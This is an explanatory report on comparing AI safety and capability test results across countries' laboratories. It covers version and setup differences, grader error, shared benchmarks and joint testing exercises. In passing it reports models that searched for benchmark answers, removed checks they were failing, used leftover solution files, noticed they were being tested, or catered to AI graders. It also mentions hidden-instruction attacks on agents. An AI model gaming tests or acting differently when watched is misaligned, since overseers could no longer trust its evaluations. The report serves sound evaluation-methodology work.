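Low scores can mislead as well. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, consists of small puzzle games whose rules the model has to discover. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on it in July 2026, although the same model had solved a long-standing mathematical problem and finished a Pokémon game. A prediction based on that score would have underestimated the model's ability to learn during a long task, and the same error in a safety test would make a dangerous model look harmless.

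CAISI's simulated tests of hidden instructions might not predict how the shop software responds when a shopper holds a written card in front of a camera. The Lisbon company could check by testing several versions of the product both in the simulation and in the shop. If the same versions do worst in both, the company can give the foreign result more weight.

### The same version of the model

A model's name may not identify which version was tested. ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September 2026 with a score of 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test of abstract reasoning. In October it lists a version with "1017" added to the name and a score of 78.1%. A report on "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" could refer to either version.

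Even an exact version number may not fully identify what was tested. Companies that run models for customers sometimes store the parameters less precisely to save money, or limit how much text the model can take in at once, and either can change the answers. The Network advises evaluators to record which company served the model, and to compare a few early results with published scores before running the full test. CAISI made such a comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

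Safeguards make a larger difference. NIST acknowledges that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, so CAISI and a European laboratory could correctly report very different rates of dangerous answers for the same model. A test report therefore has to state whether the safeguards were on and whether the testers tried to bypass them.

If a model is openly available, the second laboratory can download its files and compare digital fingerprints to confirm that they are identical to those the first laboratory tested. With a closed model, the second laboratory depends on the developer to keep the tested version running and to identify it honestly.

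### The same test setup

ARC Prize runs some models on ARC-AGI-3 in two ways. In its standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup uses features the developer designed for the model. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
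| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard and adapted scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard score for Fable 5.2. The 97.7% for Fable comes from ARC Prize's results list, whose figures for the other models match the adapted runs. Of the two strongest models, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable by about two points on the adapted setup and trails it by 11 on the standard one. Two countries using different setups could therefore rank these models in opposite orders without either laboratory making an error.

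No fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the earlier Astra model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The adapted setup added 36 points at the highest level but 80 at the "low" level, where it raised the score from 17.5% to 98%. On the standard setup, the model did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little.

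OpenAI had investigated the cause in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI prefers the higher figure, but its explanation is specific enough for others to check, and ARC Prize now reports both setups.

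The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the role of the harness, which is the software around the model. With much the same two harness features, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. The first score comes from the public games and the second from games that ARC Prize does not publish, but a gap that large suggests the newer model was also far better.

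A regulator should choose the test setup according to what it wants to know. To find out whether a model could help an attacker, testers should use the setup that brings out its full ability, because an attacker would do the same. When assessing the shop software, they should instead use the setup the shops will have. Similarly, under the Network's guidance, evaluators should score answers the same way every time but may adapt prompts and settings to each model when measuring its full ability.

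### How many times the model has to succeed

In most benchmarks, a model answers each question once, or succeeds if any of several attempts is right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and 18 models answered them several times.

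The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a group, the same five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. With gaps this large, a score means little unless the report states how many attempts the model had and how many had to succeed. The figures do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong.

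The same choice affects safety results. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer on 1% of tries, whatever the prompt. A laboratory that asks each prompt once will report 1%. If another laboratory asks each prompt ten times and counts any unsafe answer, it will report about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). But if another model always fails on the same 1% of prompts and never on the others, both laboratories will report 1%. A foreign assessor needs the results of the individual attempts to tell these two models apart.

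### Stated uncertainty, and two laboratories that disagree

Suppose a Portuguese laboratory finds 8% unsafe answers and an American one finds 12%, each with 200 prompts drawn independently from the same large pool. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.08 × 0.92/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/200) ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points.

The 95% interval is the difference of 4 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −1.9 to 9.9 points. It includes zero, so chance could explain the gap. With 500 prompts each, the interval narrows to between 0.3 and 7.7 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

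Testing with more prompts would make it clearer that the laboratories get different results, but would not show which result is more accurate. The difference may come entirely from the graders. Suppose 4% of the answers are unsafe and both laboratories use an AI model to judge them. Each judge correctly flags 90% of the unsafe answers, but the Portuguese one also flags 5% of the safe answers and the American one 9%. The Portuguese laboratory will then report 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05, or about 8%, and the American laboratory about 12%. Both figures are far above the true 4%, and adding prompts would not correct them.

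A receiving authority can include this kind of error in the interval if it knows how much setups usually matter. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates, n the number of prompts at each laboratory, and τ the typical shift that a laboratory's own setup causes, measured as a standard deviation. If the two shifts are independent, the variance of the difference is

p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n + 2τ².

Only the terms divided by n shrink as the test gets longer. With τ at 2 percentage points, the intervals look like this:

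| Prompts per laboratory | 95% interval, chance alone | 95% interval, chance and setup |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.9 to 9.9 | −4.1 to 12.1 |
| 500 | 0.3 to 7.7 | −2.7 to 10.7 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 to 5.2 | −1.7 to 9.7 |

Adding prompts cannot make the last interval narrower than −1.5 to 9.5. Agreeing on a grader would cost the laboratories less than running more prompts. Nobody has a reliable general value for τ, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it can be far more than 2 points for agents.

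If both laboratories give the model the same 200 prompts, they can also compare their verdicts one by one. Suppose the American laboratory flags the 16 answers that the Portuguese one flags, plus 8 more. If neither laboratory were stricter than the other, the chance that all eight disagreements would go the same way is 2 × (½)⁸, or about 0.8%. The laboratories have then found a real difference with 200 prompts, and their staff can read the eight answers to find out why.

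### Test items the model has not seen

Published questions can end up in training data, as can the photographs in a public face-recognition benchmark. ARC Prize therefore keeps part of its collection unpublished, and Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their questions.

Models can also find answers during the test. The Network's guidance mentions models that searched for benchmark answers online, removed checks they were failing, or found solution files left in the test environment. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and searching the test records for cheating.

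Testers can also spoil their own results by adjusting prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to find good settings and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result. The final score is then based on fewer items than the full test contains. If the two laboratories have 500 prompts each but keep only 125 for the final run, the interval for their 4-point difference widens to between −3.4 and 11.4.

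Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for another country to check a result, but sharing them with more laboratories makes a leak more likely. Testing a closed model through the developer's own service can also reveal the questions to the developer. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an article by Britain's AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, while evaluators withhold sensitive material such as questions about weapons. One workable compromise would be to write twice as many questions as a test needs, divide them in half at random, and give the foreign laboratory the half that the first laboratory didn't use.

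### A model that behaves alike in tests and in use

Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emission limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only while it ran. The laboratories measured correctly, but their results did not predict what the cars emitted on the road. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions from cars in traffic.

An AI model can also detect signs that it is being tested, such as an unusually neat scenario or a company that doesn't exist, without being programmed to do so. In 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The Network recommends that evaluators report such remarks and discuss how they affect the result. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, which researchers cannot yet measure reliably.

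Better paperwork helps less with this condition than with any of the others. If every laboratory uses the same artificial scenario, they may all get the same reassuring number. The Lisbon company can reduce the risk by taking test material from the shop's real cameras, as far as privacy law allows, and by comparing the laboratory results with incidents after the sale. Test results for a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can't be compared with ordinary use, because there hasn't been any.

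### Laboratories checked on shared samples

In proficiency testing, which is used in many fields, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. This can reveal errors that each laboratory would miss alone. Laboratories once reported very different values for the same blood sample in diabetes tests because they used different methods. A standardisation programme that began in the United States in 1996 compared the methods against reference laboratories, and the results moved much closer together.

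AI testing could copy this in two rounds. The organiser would first send every laboratory the same 1,000 recorded answers to grade, with reference verdicts that a panel of experts had agreed on. Differences in this round could come only from the grading. Each laboratory would then run the whole test on the same downloadable model, and any further disagreement would come from prompts, settings or software. Repeating the exercise would also produce an estimate of τ. No permanent scheme of this kind yet covers dangerous abilities in general-purpose models. The nearest equivalent is a series of joint tests by government institutes.

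### What the joint tests found

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name at a meeting in San Diego, where the UK also became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Members have published three joint tests.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
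| Subject | General knowledge, invented answers, use of several languages | Safeguards in ten languages | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Several open and closed models |
| Led by | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | UK, Singapore, Japan |

In the first exercise, members wrote down their methods and compared how the differences affected the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that they also ran the model on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and debugged the code together. Members had to do this even for questions with fairly clear answers, so there is little reason to assume that two laboratories will get comparable results because they appear to run the same benchmark.

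For *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested AI models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about subjects such as crime and privacy, and people and AI judges graded the answers. How well safeguards held varied by language, as did how closely the AI judges agreed with the human reviewers. An English result therefore can't be relied on for Telugu, and a gap between two languages may partly reflect the grader. The members also found that literal translation was not enough, because a scam that makes sense in one country may not make sense in another.

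*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint test of AI agents that covered leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. The test was meant to improve testing methods, so its scores are a poor basis for ranking models. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because an early choice, such as which tool to try, changes the steps that follow.

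UK AISI lists nine participants in the agent test, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists those in the language test. The United States is on neither list. CAISI still works with the participants on methods and has written a paper with UK AISI on how to analyse test records. But the EU and the United States have less practice in comparing results with each other than their membership of the Network suggests.

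### Efforts to agree on common methods

NIST has drafted guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, known as AI 800-2, and the Network based much of its own document on it. Both cover choosing a benchmark, designing the procedure and running the test. Perhaps the most useful advice for a foreign assessor is the Network's recommendation that evaluators keep every input and output, the judge's verdicts, the model version, the company that served it, the settings and the exact version of the test code. With those records, the Lisbon company could regrade a sample of the American answers in an afternoon without access to the model.

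The Network's guidance leaves out much of what regulators most want to know, including tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people, and how to interpret results. It refers evaluators elsewhere for most of the detail on agents. UK AISI reports that the members will work on further guidance, particularly on agents. For now, governments agree most on methods for question-and-answer tests, and these do not cover CAISI's published findings on hijacked agents and overridden safeguards.

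The guidance could still have some legal use in Europe. The Network notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires a developer's evaluations to be reproducible and their results to hold outside the test conditions. A developer that followed the guidance and kept full records would find it easier to show the AI Office that its evaluations meet both requirements.

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, are developing a series of standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, which includes work on adversarial testing. The series can give laboratories common terms and procedures, and give accreditation bodies a standard to check laboratories against. It is unlikely to specify which prompts to use, so two laboratories could both follow it and still produce results that are not comparable.

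AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closer to a shared test. It measures how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, using one set of prompts that developers can practise on and another that stays hidden. It uses the same automated graders for every model and awards one of five grades, mostly by comparing the share of bad answers with that of reference models. This meets several of the conditions. But "Good" means only that a model is roughly as safe as the reference models, so a government that wants to know whether a 1% rate of bad answers is acceptable needs the underlying rates.

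Singapore's AI Verify began as a testing framework and toolkit for companies. Singapore and NIST have published a comparison of AI Verify with NIST's framework for managing AI risks. A company can use the comparison to see which documents serve both frameworks, but it does not make their test results interchangeable. Singapore's starter kit for testing applications may be more useful to a notified body because it covers finished products as well as the models inside them.

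### Which results countries could share first

Proof that a model can do something dangerous is the easiest result to share. If CAISI records a model breaking into a test network, a European laboratory can examine the record and repeat the attempt, and a single success confirms the result. The two don't have to agree on benchmarks, acceptable error rates or average scores. One demonstration can also prove that a product has a particular fault. The notified body could act on one video of the shop software following an instruction written on a card.

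Countries could next accept each other's scores on fixed tasks with clear answers, if the model can be downloaded and the scores come with full records. The receiving country can then confirm which version was tested, re-grade the answers and repeat part of the test. Results for closed models require more trust in the developer, though it would help if the developer promised to keep the tested version available.

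Countries should not rely on each other's rates of unsafe answers until laboratories have compared their graders in each language. They should be slowest to rely on a finding that a model cannot do something, because a foreign authority cannot easily tell how hard the testers tried. For example, GPT-6 Astra failed most of ARC-AGI-3 on the standard setup at low effort. A tester who stopped there would have reported that the model lacked an ability it had almost completely.

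### Whether a shared benchmark gives every country the same blind spot

Countries that rely on the same benchmark can all miss the same fault. If a test has a 30% chance of missing a fault, that chance is still 30% when ten countries use the test. Three different tests with the same miss rate and independent errors would all miss the fault only 2.7% of the time. The errors of real tests overlap, so the benefit would be smaller, but it would rarely be zero.

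Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Governments that had agreed on a text-only benchmark would have shared a blind spot for most of these failures, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Automated testing adds to the danger because it favours whatever a machine can grade easily. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would reward, so if every laboratory used the same AI judge, such a model could score well in all of them by catering to that judge. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train for a single test that gave them access to every market.

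Countries should still keep some tests in common. If the Portuguese and American laboratories used different prompts, graders and settings, nobody could tell whether a difference in their results came from the model or the method. Countries can use a small set of shared tasks to check that their laboratories measure consistently, and spend the rest of their testing budget on their own tests. They should replace the shared tasks regularly and use more than one kind of grader.

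The separate tests only help if countries tell each other when the results conflict. If a Kenyan laboratory finds that a safeguard fails in Kiswahili, that failure would not show up in a good score on the shared English questions. Other countries should then add the Kiswahili test to their own before they accept the next certificate or evaluation for the same model.
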